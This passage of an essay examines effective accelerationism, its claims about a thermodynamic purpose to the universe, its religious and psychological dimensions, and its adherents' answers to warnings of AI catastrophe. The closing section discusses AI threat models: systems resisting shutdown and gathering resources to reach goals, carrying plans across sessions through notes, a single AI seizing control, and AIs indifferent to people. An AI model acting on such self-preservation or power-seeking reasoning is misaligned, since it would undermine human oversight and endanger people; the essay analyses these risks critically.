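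Giulio Prisco, an Italian futurist who calls himself a cosmist, connects these older ideas with e/acc. In *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (Turing Church, 2023), he wrote that e/acc gave him "similar vibes" to extropy, an optimistic philosophy of science and human empowerment that had excited him in the 1990s. He agreed that "we should align with the will of the universe", but he thought that explaining life and consciousness would take new physics, perhaps very different from today's. So a person can accept the founders' purpose while doubting that their physics is enough to establish it, which is how religious belief in a cosmic purpose usually works.

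### Three readings from outside

Émile Torres, a philosopher and one of the movement's harshest critics, calls Verdon's view "a grand, eschatological vision" in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*. Eschatology is the part of theology concerned with the final fate of humanity and the world. Torres, a former longtermist, regards e/acc as closely related to longtermism, the view that what matters most is how our actions affect the very distant future. Although the two movements quarrel, both want to fill space with an enormous civilisation and to maximise something, which is energy use for e/acc and moral value for longtermism. The founders claim to differ from transhumanists in having no allegiance to biology, but Torres replies that most transhumanists have none either. One piece of evidence is a remark by Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose paper had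 alarmed bayeslord, that permanently ruling out a transformation of human nature might itself be an existential catastrophe.

This is a good answer to the founders' claim to be more radical than their opponents. But Torres goes too far in placing the two camps "about an inch apart" on a map of ideologies five feet wide. Two groups can hope for the same ultimate future and still disagree about whether the next step toward it will kill everyone. Torres calls that disagreement the most significant one between the camps, and it's the one that matters for deciding whether to regulate AI.

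In Burning Shore's *God is a Fiery Accelerant* (2025), Erik Davis, who writes about religion and technology, admits he was wrong to expect libertarian technologists and conservative Christians to fall out within Donald Trump's coalition. He now sees them converging on a Christian form of accelerationism. His main example is the investor Peter Thiel, who wants technologists to see themselves as helping God to build the kingdom of heaven on Earth. Thiel also fears the Antichrist, whom he expects to arrive as a world government that regulates technology in the name of peace and safety. Verdon fears much the same government, but his reasons come from information theory and the biology of parasites.

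Davis mentions AI accelerationism only in passing, as a kind of self-confidence that doesn't need scripture. He also reports that Garry Tan, who had put "e/acc" in his profile in 2023, hosted Code & Cosmos, a gathering on Christianity and technology, in October 2024. For Tan, the label evidently doesn't rule out an interest in an older religion. Davis warns that with Bay Area technologists it's impossible to separate "memes, hype, trendy journalism" from real changes in what people value.

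E/acc is much less religious than the philosophy it came from. The 2025 research essay *notes towards an accelerationist theology*, by roselyddon, follows Nick Land from the insistent atheism of his first book to a belief in "Gnon", the reversed initials of "Nature or Nature's God". In 2023 Land wrote, "Eternity throbs with angels." After his group moved from the University of Warwick to a flat in Leamington Spa, its members practised numerology and tried to summon demons. Land also described superintelligence as something that reaches back from the future to bring about its own creation. The founders of e/acc adopted Land's account of capital but not these beliefs and practices.

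### How much of it is a joke?

In his first tweet about e/acc, which The New Atlantis quotes, Jezos announced it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He has since been open about using jokes as a method. He told Baker-White that anyone creating an ideology in the age of social media has to design it to go viral. In AlphaGrowth's recording, he says "memes are upstream of capital and technology".

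He gave his fullest explanation to Manifold, saying that Twitter's algorithm rewarded both violent agreement and violent disagreement, which pushed opinion on any subject to two extremes. He decided to take the position directly opposite the dominant view, wherever his own views fell between safety and unrestrained acceleration. He invented an "instrumental character", Beff Jezos, whose manner needn't match his own, and found that a hundred quick tweets a day reached more people than one careful one. He denied that this was a role-playing game or "kayfabe", the wrestlers' custom of never admitting that a fight is staged.

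A single post is weak evidence of what Verdon believes, especially if it mentions a god. His long interviews are better evidence, since he says he saves his nuanced arguments for them. He repeats the cosmology there without joking, and he is working with scientists to publish it. He seems to exaggerate in his tone and perhaps his politics, but not in his claim that physics gives history a direction.

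The mixture of joking and belief has a precedent too. Philosophy for Life's *Accelerationism, amphetamine philosophy, and the Death Trip* quotes a text in which Land's group saw no difference in principle between "a universe, a religion, and a hoax". The group was describing hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true, and such a belief can start as a prank. Verdon's side business in digital collectibles began as an April Fools' joke and then made real money, and he once described it as "meta-ironic" at first and later "post-ironic". The same could be said of e/acc. The joke also protects the doctrine, because critics who object to the thermodynamic god look humourless, while sympathisers can still take it seriously.

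### How many people believe it?

Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* offers interviews and tweets about the people who use the label, but no survey figures, so the share who believe in thermodynamic teleology has to be inferred. Most of the evidence suggests that it's small.

Some explanations of why people adopt the e/acc label involve identity and belonging, not entropy. Daniel Bashir, an engineer and editor whom Santiago Cortés interviewed, noticed that people who felt strongly about e/acc tied their identity to being "builders" or founders. Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the tag to naming your university in your profile, as a way to show that you belong to something good and share an enemy. One Twitter user called such labels "pronouns for tech people".

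A commenter in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* thought the real difference between e/acc and its opponents is whether they trust markets to keep AI aligned with what people want. Even Verdon, when he told Manifold that San Francisco's founders lean towards e/acc, said this was because they are "more pro-capitalist" and because the city has start-up accelerators. He didn't mention the second law.

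Some people do believe that the universe has a thermodynamic purpose. A critic in *what are some good critiques of e acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained of adherents who "worship entropy" and argue "unironically" that increasing it is the purpose of the universe. When the critic pointed out that a tendency needn't be good, they replied that it was pointless to fight the universe because you would lose. The critic is hostile and doesn't say how many such arguments there were, but the replies do sound sincere.

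Probably only a small core of the movement believes in a thermodynamic purpose, while a much larger group likes technology, markets and the jokes. It would be unfair to assume that everyone who uses the label believes in a thermodynamic god. But critics didn't make the belief up, since the movement's main spokesman holds it.

### Is AI safety a cult?

E/acc's supporters make the same accusation against people who fear AI. Verdon told Manifold that the heads of AI laboratories had used "this cult" to recruit clever staff who were obsessed with creating superintelligence. He said that someone at Lighthaven whose friends are all effective altruists risks being "excommunicated" for changing their mind, and that fear of losing their tribe makes people reject good arguments. John Greer, one of the filmmakers, added that someone at the conference had been dismayed to hear that Verdon would get a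 platform.

This has some merit, because it's hard to decide that your circle is wrong when your job, your housing and most of your friends come from it. The strongest example on this side is the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community around LessWrong. Prosecutors have brought murder charges against people associated with the group. Accelerationism also has a troubling fringe in kali/acc, an online scene that mixes Land's ideas with far-right esotericism and imagery of eating disorders. According to roselyddon, people call it a cult "with reason".

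However, the word "cult" doesn't fit either main movement well. In ordinary use, a cult has a leader who controls members' lives and makes it hard to leave. People can leave e/acc by deleting the label from their profiles. People who worry about AI disagree in public about many things, including whether to work at the laboratories or campaign to close them. Verdon was also filmed making his complaint at a conference that doomers attended, in a building where, by his account, they set the tone. Groups that expel dissenters don't usually give them a place to speak.

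His own side also depends on friends, investors and status. He spoke of "converting people in the real world" and said he can "flip" people when they meet him in person. If social pressure is a reason to discount a belief, that applies to his converts too.

### What the word "religion" can prove

Calling a belief religious doesn't show that it's false. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". Some physicists disliked the idea partly because it sounded like the Book of Genesis. In 1951 Pope Pius XII made the opposite mistake and welcomed the new cosmology as support for the doctrine of creation. This dismayed Lemaître, who wanted to keep his physics and his faith apart. Astronomers eventually accepted that the universe had a hot, dense beginning because they detected the radiation left over from it.

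E/acc's argument from physics fails because dissipative adaptation doesn't imply the founders' conclusions, and it would still fail if they had never used the word "god". Likewise, claims that AI could cause a catastrophe may be right even if some of the people who make them behave like a sect.

The comparison with religion does affect how much weight to give the number of believers. Wide agreement is some evidence for a belief when people have little to gain from it except being right. It is weaker evidence when the belief also brings them friends, status or a sense of purpose, because many might then hold it whether or not it was true. This applies equally to an engineer who finds purpose in helping civilisation climb the Kardashev scale and to one whose social life is organised around preventing an AI catastrophe.

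## What does the belief give the people who hold it?

A belief can comfort people or give them direction whether or not it is true. Psychologists who study this usually ask what makes people feel that their lives have meaning. *The three meanings of meaning in life* (Martela and Steger, 2016) divides that feeling into three parts. Coherence is the sense that one's life is comprehensible. Purpose means having aims and a direction. Significance is the sense that one's life has value and is worth living.

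A person can have one part of meaning without the others. A prisoner may understand how he came to be in his cell and still have nothing to aim for. In *Meaning is about mattering*, Costin and Vignoles (2020) separately tested coherence, purpose and significance, which they call mattering, beginning with 314 social media users. They urged other psychologists, who had mostly studied coherence and purpose, to pay more attention to mattering.

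### What e/acc offers for each part

E/acc gives its believers coherence because they can fit bacteria, companies and careers into one story. Verdon extends it to his private life. When one of the filmmakers asked him in the Manifold interview how many times he had been in love, he said a couple. He agreed that love was a distraction, but also called it "the biological imperative" and suggested that the brain may be seeking "constructive trauma" from which it can emerge stronger. For someone who thinks this way, heartbreak fits into the same story. Astrology can also explain every break-up, so a belief doesn't have to be true to have this effect.

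The main source of purpose Verdon offers is the "Kardashev gradient", which he recommended to Hsu's frightened young man. Following it means taking "the direction of greatest ascent within your action space", the available option that would move civilisation furthest up the Kardashev scale.

A gradient is the direction in which a slope rises fastest. A walker in thick fog can climb a hill by repeatedly feeling for the steepest way up and taking a step. Engineers train AI systems in much the same way, except that they go downhill, towards fewer errors. As career advice, following the gradient appeals to an anxious person because he only has to find the best next step from where he is, without seeing the whole route.

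But nobody can measure the gradient. If an engineer's whole career added a one-gigawatt power station to the world's supply, civilisation would rise by about two millionths of a point on the Kardashev scale, by the standard formula. No one can predict changes that small well enough to choose between a rocket company and a biotech firm. Following the gradient can also leave someone on top of a small hill when reaching a nearby mountain would require going down first. Verdon seems to use the gradient more as encouragement than as a calculation. He told the young man to find a way for his passions to do some good in the world, and admitted that this "seems like cliché".

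Effective altruists have given similar career advice since 2011 through the non-profit 80,000 Hours. Both movements tell talented young people that their choice of job could matter enormously, but they disagree about which jobs are good.

The promise of significance is the most dramatic of the three. In the "thermodynamic god" post that Reason quotes, people who design chips are building that god's "conduit". Verdon wanted engineers to feel like heroes, and he feels that he matters too. John Greer, another of the filmmakers, told him that a one-page summary of the history of AI would include him. Verdon found this surreal, and later said that since leaving graduate school to work near Google co-founder Sergey Brin, he had felt like "one of the characters" in the game.

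He thinks everybody should aim to be a player too. But he said that people who only want a simple job and a family think of themselves as "just like this automaton in this system", and that playing at a larger scale takes a certain amount of intelligence. So his philosophy gives much more significance to a founder than to a nurse or a bus driver. Most people find meaning in their families and friends, so they would get little from a theory that ranks lives by the scale on which people operate.

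The "e/acc" label may let people share in the significance without founding anything. Santiago Cortés noticed that many people who had added it to their profiles were ordinary users. She thought they might hope to group themselves with the "protagonists of technocapitalism", such as Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan.

### Verdon's account of his own life

Verdon offered his own career as an example of following the gradient. He said he left a secure position in quantum computing because his life is limited and he thought he could do more by making AI use less energy. Lonsdale writes in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X, Google's laboratory for speculative projects.

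Extropic, the company he left to found, designs what he calls thermodynamic computers. Electrons in a chip jiggle at random, and an ordinary chip spends energy to keep that jiggling from flipping its switches by mistake. Many AI programs need random numbers, so Extropic wants to use the jiggling to generate them. In October 2025 its researchers estimated that such chips could match graphics processors on a simple image benchmark while using about one ten-thousandth of the energy. That estimate came from modelling, and the benchmark is much less demanding than running a large language model.

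The part of the interview that Manifold labels "Beff Jezos Origin Story" begins while Verdon was still at Google X, where he worked on secret projects and felt watched. He came to think that the limits on what he could say were also limiting what he could think. Then the pandemic left him isolated, and he felt he was losing his mind. He opened an anonymous account so that strangers would judge his ideas without knowing his status, and he named it after Amazon's founder so that people would connect him with the wrong company. He and bayeslord wrote the movement's main text during a two-week holiday, which he expected to be his last for at least ten years because he was about to start Extropic.

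By his own account, Verdon felt shut in and then found an audience, a cause and a larger job. He said he used to talk about being "higher agency", meaning more able to change the world around him, and then became so.

It's harder to tell whether the philosophy caused the career change. He had apparently decided to start the company before he wrote the text. Later in the interview he gave a plainer reason for leaving quantum computing, which was that the hardware hadn't caught up with his algorithms and he "got impatient". The episode notes for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Pushing compute to the limits of physics* (2025) likewise describe how he dreamed of space travel as a boy, became a physicist and hit roadblocks with conventional physics and computing. People often leave stalled fields without such a philosophy, and founders also hope to make money.

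The theory may still have helped Verdon. Someone about to spend ten years on a risky project can use a belief that makes the risk seem worthwhile. He said Extropic would never have happened if he hadn't been a "slightly insane" optimist. He may be right about himself, but the founders of failed companies were usually optimists too.

He also described messages from other people who he said had been "full doomers and really depressed" before they found e/acc. He recalled that one started a company instead of joining an AI safety laboratory. These are second-hand reports from the movement's founder, and people whom e/acc made more miserable would be unlikely to write to him. Of the adherents who have spoken for themselves, Prisco compared e/acc with the excitement of extropy, and bayeslord recalled the late-night audio rooms where the founders found that they agreed. For bayeslord, at least,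 much of the pleasure seems to have come from the company of the others.

### Does losing control make people believe in progress?

Verdon's story resembles an idea that psychologists have tested on other people. According to compensatory control theory, people dislike seeing the world as random, and when they can't control their own lives, they take comfort in the thought that something else keeps order, such as God or a strong government. In *Start making sense*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Amsterdam, Rutjens (2012) asks whether a belief in human progress can give the same comfort. The thesis describes four studies that he and two colleagues first published as *Yes we can* (2010).

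| People | How their control differed | What the researchers measured | Less control | More control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | They recalled an event that they couldn't or could control | Rating of the author of an essay that called progress an illusion, from 1 to 9 | 4.42 | 5.63 |
| 155 | They gave reasons why the future is uncontrollable or controllable | The same rating, from those who read that essay | 4.06 | 5.01 |
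| 43 | 25 were on a flight and 18 were on a campus | Belief in progress, from 1 to 7 | 4.13 | 3.41 |
| 43 from a group of 96 | They did both of the writing tasks above | Rise in a line they drew to show technological progress up to 2100, with a maximum of about 18 mm | 17.8 mm | 14.1 mm |

In the essay studies, the essay attacked progress, so a low rating counts as a defence of it. To check whether people who feel helpless are harsher about any complaint, the researchers gave half of the 155 participants an essay that criticised the Dutch railways instead. Both groups gave its author almost the same rating, 4.61 and 4.71.

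The people who drew lines also drew one for moral progress. Those who had thought about lacking control drew a rise of 6.8 mm by 2100, while those who had thought about being in control expected almost no progress and drew a rise of 1.1 mm. Rutjens found this revealing because he agreed with the philosopher John Gray that technological progress is plain to see, while moral progress takes faith. In the larger group of 96, people who had thought about lacking control also gave stem-cell research and nanotechnology a higher priority for funding, so the effect seemed to extend to practical choices.

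The flight study is the weakest of the four. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the plane or the campus, and people who can afford to fly may be more optimistic to begin with. Being on a plane might also remind passengers of what technology can do. Rutjens argued against this with an analysis in which the passengers' lower sense of control accounted for the difference, but an analysis of 43 people can't reliably separate the two explanations.

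Farias, Newheiser and colleagues (2013), in *Scientific faith*, measured belief in science with statements such as "All the tasks human beings face are soluble by science." The 52 rowers they questioned less than an hour before a race were more stressed than 48 others questioned at a training session, and scored higher on belief in science, 4.03 against 3.54 on a six-point scale. The researchers then asked 60 staff and students at two British universities to write about either their own death or dental pain. Those who wrote about death scored higher, 3.94 against 3.41.

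Farias and colleagues distinguished belief in science from belief in progress. A person can trust science above everything else and still expect a terrible future. Many people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe fit that description, so these results, if they hold up, may apply to e/acc's opponents as much as to its supporters.

It is doubtful that they hold up. *Compensatory control and religious beliefs* (Hoogeveen, Wagenmakers and colleagues, 2018) repeated a well-known 2008 experiment in which people who had thought about lacking control expressed more belief in a God who controls events. The replication tested 829 people in the Netherlands and the United States, more than twice as many as in all four progress studies together. FORRT's *God and the government*, an entry in an atlas of replications, records the result as a failure because belief in a controlling God did not increase.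 Aaron Kay, who led the original experiment, co-wrote the replication, so it's hard to blame the failure on researchers who misunderstood his method.

This doesn't directly refute the progress studies, since Hoogeveen and colleagues asked about God. But Rutjens relied on the same theory and similar writing tasks, with much smaller groups. Losing control may strengthen belief in progress even if it doesn't strengthen belief in God. *Control Deprivation Decreases, Not Increases, Belief in a Controlling God* (2019) describes an online experiment in which losing control weakened that belief among people who think of themselves as highly independent. The researchers had reasoned that such people would rather regain control themselves than hand it to someone else. If so, a philosophy that encourages engineers to build things might suit them better than one based on trusting a higher power, though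 nobody has tested this on engineers.

The evidence from reminders of death is no stronger. In a classic experiment from 1994, Americans who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for the writer of a pro-American essay over the writer of an anti-American one. Many Labs 4, published in 2022, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants and found no such effect, even in laboratories that had followed advice from the original researchers. Defenders of the theory objected that the project had departed from its plan for how many people each laboratory should test. The second experiment by Farias and colleagues used the same kind of reminder on only 60 people, and its overall statistical test narrowly missed the usual threshold, so it now provides little evidence. The comparison of rowers doesn't depend on reminders of death, but the rowers weren't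 randomly assigned to groups.

It is still plausible that frightened people believe more strongly in progress. But the experiments are too small, and closely related ones have failed too badly, for anyone to explain e/acc that way with confidence.

### Are believers in progress happier?

The evidence on happiness comes from far more people. In *Belief in scientific-technological progress and life satisfaction*, Stavrova, Ehlebracht and Fetchenhauer (2016) first analysed a representative sample of the Dutch population, nearly 1,500 people according to Hot Air's *Science is a good substitute for God* (2016). Those who believed more strongly in scientific and technological progress tended to be more satisfied with their lives, and this belief predicted satisfaction better than religious belief did.

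The researchers then looked at 72 countries. According to an account from their own university, University of Cologne's *believing in scientific progress makes people more satisfied than believing in god*, belief in progress went with greater satisfaction in 69 of them. Religiosity went with greater satisfaction in only 23, and with lower satisfaction in ten.

That pattern doesn't show that the belief makes anyone happy. Good health and a good salary give a person reasons both to be satisfied and to think that technology is working out well. Stavrova and colleagues propose that belief in progress gives people a sense of control over their lives, which makes them more satisfied. Their data would also fit the reverse, in which people who already feel in control become optimistic about the future.

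These results also seem to conflict with the flight study. Among Rutjens's 43 people, those who felt less control believed more in progress, whereas in the surveys, those who believed more in progress felt more control. Both could be true if people turn to the belief when they feel little control and it then makes them feel more in control. But that explanation needs evidence that the belief has this effect, which Farias and colleagues said they hadn't tested.

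In an experiment described in Pacific Standard's *Faith in Scientific Progress Decreases Eco-Friendly Behavior*, Meijers and Rutjens had students read an article that affirmed scientific progress. These students were then less likely to see the world as disorderly. They also had weaker intentions to protect the environment and were less likely to pick organic food on a virtual shopping trip. So feeling reassured that things are under control may lead people to take fewer precautions.

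Verdon's version of the belief offers two kinds of reassurance. He told Manifold that he is "at peace" with whatever kinds of mind the future brings, since nobody can stop the exploration that leads to them. He also said that the world is "way more steerable than you think". It's hard to defend both claims as philosophy, but believing that progress is inevitable can help a person when there is nothing to be done, and believing that the world is steerable can help when they are able to act.

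Stavrova and colleagues also found that belief in progress was more strongly associated with satisfaction where many other people shared it. That might help explain why e/acc would be more rewarding in an online community or a city full of start-up founders. The same presumably holds for people in Berkeley who agree with one another that AI is dangerous. Their belief also helps them make sense of the world and gives them work that they can believe matters, perhaps more than anything else ever has.

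None of these researchers studied e/acc. Rutjens's participants were Dutch, mostly women and on average in their early twenties, and believing that life will get better is much less specific than believing in a thermodynamic purpose. No published survey seems to have measured whether e/acc's supporters find their lives more meaningful than similar people do. A good one would follow newcomers over time and compare them with people who took up AI safety, because joining almost any cause might make life feel more meaningful for a while.

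### Does serving a cosmic aim make a life meaningful?

Even if a survey found that e/acc's supporters feel their lives are full of meaning, they could still be wrong. In 1970 the philosopher Richard Taylor imagined that the gods, having condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, took pity on him and gave him a drug that made him love rolling stones. Taylor thought this fulfilment was as much meaning as a life could have, but many philosophers have disagreed, because the stone still rolls back down and nobody is better off.

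Verdon should agree with them. He objects to a life of drugs and virtual reality even if the person living it is blissful. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued for this view in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked, and thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things, not just feel as if we had. If pleasant feelings aren't enough, then a pleasant feeling of cosmic purpose isn't either.

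Even if the purpose is real, it may not give people's lives meaning. In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Nozick pointed out that whether a role in God's plan would give our lives meaning depends on the role. God might have created us as a warning to some more important species, or as food for travellers passing through the galaxy. We would then be part of a plan far larger than ourselves, but we would be appalled to learn what our part was.

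The roles that e/acc's physics suggests for people are not much better. If the universe's purpose is to turn free energy into heat, people serve it by giving off heat, but only feebly compared with bare ground in sunlight. If its purpose is to produce machine intelligence, people may be the "biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" that Elon Musk hoped in 2014 they weren't. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then has nothing more to do. Nick Land accepts something like that role for humanity, and Verdon is untroubled by futures in which humanity turns out to have it.

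A supporter could point out that nobody designed the thermodynamic process, so nobody is using us, which makes our role less insulting than being bred for food. But because nobody had a plan for us, we also have no role in the ordinary sense, just as a stone in a river doesn't have the job of being worn smooth. Supporters who value the process can choose to help it, but then the meaning comes from their choice and from whether they chose well.

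Thomas Nagel, another American philosopher, argued against the idea that scale determines whether our lives have meaning. In "The Absurd" (1971), he considered the complaint that our lives are meaningless because nothing we do will matter in a million years. He replied that, by the same reasoning, nothing that happens in a million years matters now, including the fact that our actions won't matter then. He also thought that if our lives are absurd at our present size, they would be no less absurd if we filled the universe.

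Moving from 0.73 to 2 on the Kardashev scale therefore can't make a pointless life worthwhile, though settling the stars might still be a fine thing to do. Nagel's argument also implies that the smallness of the Earth doesn't make our present lives pointless. Scale matters only when there is already something good to increase. A vaccine that saves a million children is better than one that saves ten because each child's life is worth saving.

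Nagel's deeper worry was that people who step back from their daily lives to look for a larger purpose can step back from that purpose too, and ask what its point is. Someone who asks why it matters that she writes good software can also ask why it matters that civilisation captures more starlight. If she can reasonably accept the second without a further reason, then perhaps she could have accepted the first in the same way.

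The best reply on e/acc's behalf is that a person can stop when she reaches something good in itself, and that taking part in it is enough. Susan Wolf argues in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010) that a life is meaningful when someone loves things worth loving and does something for them. By this standard, an engineer who loves her work on cheap, clean power can have a very meaningful life. So can one who works on Extropic's chips, if those chips help find new medicines or lower people's bills.

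On that account, though, the meaning comes from the medicines and the bills, and it would survive if she stopped believing that the universe had a direction. That belief might keep her going through bad years, but it can't make a worthless project worthwhile. Designing a more addictive slot machine, for example, doesn't become worthwhile because the machine uses a lot of electricity.

By Wolf's standard, the meaning of an engineer's work also depends partly on what it does to other people, whatever she believes about it. Suppose she spends thirty happy years helping to build more powerful AI, certain that she is serving life's oldest tendency, and the system she helped build then kills everyone. She would have had coherence, purpose and a strong sense of significance, but her work would still have been a catastrophe. Anyone who wants their work on AI to be meaningful, and not just feel meaningful,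 therefore has a personal reason to find out whether the people who warn about AI are right.

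## How do adherents answer claims of AI catastrophe?

Supporters of e/acc respond to the claim that AI might kill everyone by saying that it probably won't, that something else matters more, or that it wouldn't be so terrible. They sometimes give all three replies in a single conversation. Only the first, an argument about likelihood, can show that the claim is wrong, so it helps to separate the replies before judging them.

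| Answer | How it bears on the danger |
|---|---|
| Many competing AIs are safer than central control | Gives a reason to think disaster less likely |
| Fear brings about what it fears | Makes the likelihood depend partly on what people believe |
| Stagnation or tyranny is the greater danger | Leaves the likelihood alone and compares it with other dangers |
| Nobody can stop progress | Changes the subject to whether prevention is possible |
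| People who warn of disaster are anxious or want power | Changes the subject to the people |
| If machines succeed us, the process continues | Accepts the outcome |

Verdon also has a few direct arguments that AI isn't as dangerous as people fear.

### Machines that don't want anything

Verdon thinks doomers picture AI as a greedy, suspicious human that has evolved to guard against threats. In the 2026 Manifold interview, he called current systems "stateless machines" that start up, read some notes, do a bit of work and shut down, like the man with no memory in the film *Memento*.

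He is right that AI needn't have human motives, but the usual worry doesn't depend on them. A system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep running and gather resources, because it can't reach the goal if someone switches it off. A system can also use notes to carry a plan from one session to the next, much as the man in *Memento* uses notes and tattoos in a hunt for his wife's killer that leaves people dead.

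Verdon accepts that machines might one day value their own survival, and his theory of persistence gives him more reason to expect this than most people have.

Verdon also told Manifold that doomers had expected a human-level AI to improve itself overnight because they didn't understand optimisation theory or the thermodynamic limits on computation. He expects progress to level off for a while, since people can build only so many nuclear reactors to power AI chips. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, which makes overnight improvement less likely and would give people time to react. But current AI is far from the physical limits. Verdon pointed out that a human brain runs on 20 watts, and guessed that Anthropic's Mythos model needs about a megawatt. If so, physics allows human-level thought for one fifty-thousandth of the power. If his own company met its efficiency target,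 progress could become very sudden.

In a March 2023 Twitter Spaces conversation with the musician Grimes, transcribed in diyhpl.us' *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), he said that people with little technical background were describing futures that the laws of physics don't allow. He compared them with the physicists who had once worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Those physicists knew it would be all right, he said, because "they did the math."

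This comparison helps his critics. The physicists had equations for the danger and worked through them before the first test in 1945. Nobody, including Verdon, has an equation for the chance that an advanced AI will turn on its makers. Even experts with equations can make mistakes. In 1954 American weapons designers overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium, and a bomb they expected to yield about 6 megatons yielded 15.

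### Would many AIs keep one another in check?

Verdon puts most of his hope in competition. He told Manifold that the greatest danger is a huge gap in capabilities, because a company or country far enough ahead could predict what its rivals would do and control them. The extreme case is a singleton, a single agent or system that controls the whole world. To prevent one, he wants people to contribute to open-source AI, work for laboratories behind the leaders, and own AIs that they control themselves. He also wants a version of the Second Amendment, the American right to bear arms, for computing power.

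The argument for having many AIs does address the likelihood of disaster. Adherents say that if one AI among thousands goes wrong, the others can help people spot the problem and contain it, whereas nobody can correct the mistakes of a single AI that runs everything. They add that an AI that expects strong opposition has less to gain from attacking.

Verdon agrees with many of his opponents that one AI could end up in control despite competition, but he disagrees about who is likely to cause this. He thinks Anthropic is obsessed with building such a singleton and may be "on the edge of creating it".

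In July 2026 an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" reportedly objected that one better replicator could take most of the energy, an objection that e/acc's own theory invites. Suppose that a thousand AI systems start with equal computing power. One doubles its computing power every six months, and the others double theirs every year. After ten years the faster system has about half of the total, and after twenty it has 99.9%, without attacking anyone.

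Fisher's theorem, which the founders use to defend variety, raises the same worry, because selection uses up variety. In the earlier example of an economy split between growing and stagnant firms, the growing firms would own more than 99% of the capital after fifty years, and average growth could hardly rise further unless new kinds of firm appeared.

A supporter can answer that growth rarely goes on undisturbed for so long. Forests contain many kinds of tree because different species do well in different places, and companies copy whatever works for their rivals. Open-source software makes copying easier. So much depends on whether a leading AI could improve itself faster than others could copy it, and we can't work that out from the principle that life tends to capture energy. Governments can also break up a company that becomes too powerful, but e/acc is reluctant to give anyone that kind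 of authority over AI.

Even a stable balance among AIs might not protect people. In the 1880s the European powers were rivals who kept one another in check, yet they divided most of Africa among themselves. If thousands of AIs are stronger than we are, we'll need at least some of them to care what happens to us, and researchers don't yet know how to guarantee that.

Spreading powerful AI would also help people who want to cause harm. At the event with Grimes, a speaker named Amjad complained that companies had withheld language models for years because of supposed dangers. He said one of these models now ran on a laptop and nothing terrible had happened. Grimes replied that someone came to her house to try to kill her a year after her home address leaked.

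Verdon proposes countering misuse with better AI for defence. That can work well for software, because a company can fix a flaw on millions of computers overnight, but it works less well against a new virus, because nobody can vaccinate eight billion people that quickly.

### Does fear cause what it fears?

Verdon's first answer is hyperstition, a belief that helps to make itself true. When Hsu asked what he would say to a frightened guest at a party, Verdon said that people who obsess over AI doom make it more likely, and that it would become much less likely if they stopped thinking about it. He later said, "The car goes where the eyes look." His explanation comes from Karl Friston's work on how brains predict the future and then act to make their predictions come true.

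For example, he said that researchers who study dangerous viruses to prevent a pandemic may let one escape. He also said that an AI company that trains a model on cyberattacks to understand them may create a weapon, and that people who talk about bombing data centres may give future machines a reason to fight back.

The best evidence for Verdon's view came up in the Manifold chapter "Debating Doom Narratives". The filmmaker John Greer reminded him that Sam Altman had given Eliezer Yudkowsky some credit for the progress of AI, and said that people in Berkeley now regretted having helped push it forward. Verdon agreed that their vivid picture of human-level AI had persuaded the leaders of AI labs that building it would be enormously profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic were both founded partly because of fears about AI, so those fears did contribute to its development.

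However, this shows only that frightened people sped AI up, which an accelerationist ought to welcome, and Verdon does credit them with starting the current boom. He would also have to show that fear makes AI more hostile. One plausible way is that language models learn from human writing, so stories about treacherous machines might teach them to behave treacherously. AI safety researchers worry about this too, but it's a reason to choose training data carefully and doesn't require people to stop thinking about the danger.

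Warnings can also prevent the disasters they predict. In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers would fail at the start of 2000 because they stored only the last two digits of the year. Companies and governments spent years fixing the problem, and little went wrong. Airlines have made flying safer by studying crashes in detail.

Verdon doesn't apply the theory consistently either. When Hsu asked him to describe a future in which the doomers win, he said he almost didn't want to think about it in case he gave them ideas, but then described at length a world government with total control. If picturing a disaster makes it more likely, his description should make tyranny more likely.

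In 2023, Grimes warned the founders that their posts about the futility of stopping AI were frightening people at non-profits into campaigning for regulation. She said she had recently begged a powerful lobbyist not to pursue it. Bayeslord said that people had to stay optimistic "no matter what" to avoid a self-fulfilling prophecy. People who follow this advice may keep up their morale, but they can't treat their optimism as evidence that AI is safe.

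### Stagnation and tyranny

The founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* calls keeping humanity in its current state "a recipe for catastrophic failure". Much of this argument doesn't depend on a belief in thermodynamic purpose. More than 150,000 people die every day, many from diseases that better technology might cure, so slowing AI down could lead to more deaths.

Adherents' best precedent is nuclear power. The podcast episode *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (Moment of Zen, 2023) has a segment on whether we'll botch AI as we "botched nuclear". Our World in Data estimates that coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, while nuclear power kills about 0.03. Where fear of reactors kept coal plants open, that caution led to more deaths.

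But the world recovered from Chernobyl, and engineers could learn from it. If an AI kills everyone, nobody gets a second attempt. Hsu raised this with Verdon, saying that Verdon's opponents would accept as much variety as possible if they could reduce the small chance of things going terribly wrong for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because extreme, unpredictable events also produce the big breakthroughs.

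People often make trades like this. Medical regulators, for example, make companies test new drugs before selling them. The tests delay some good drugs, and patients may die waiting, but medicine still advances. Whether the delay is worth it depends on how dangerous the untested drugs would be, just as the case for delaying AI depends on how likely a catastrophe is.

Verdon also compared e/acc with investing. He said that people who keep their money out of the market are safe but don't get richer, while those who take calculated risks see their wealth compound. But suppose an investment multiplies your money by 1.5 in 99 rounds out of 100 and loses all of it in the other. Average wealth grows by 48.5% a round, but if you reinvest everything each time, your chance of having any money left is only 37% after 100 rounds and below 1% after 500. Continuing to play makes sense for someone who cares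 only about average wealth, but not for someone who wants to last, which Verdon says is his goal.

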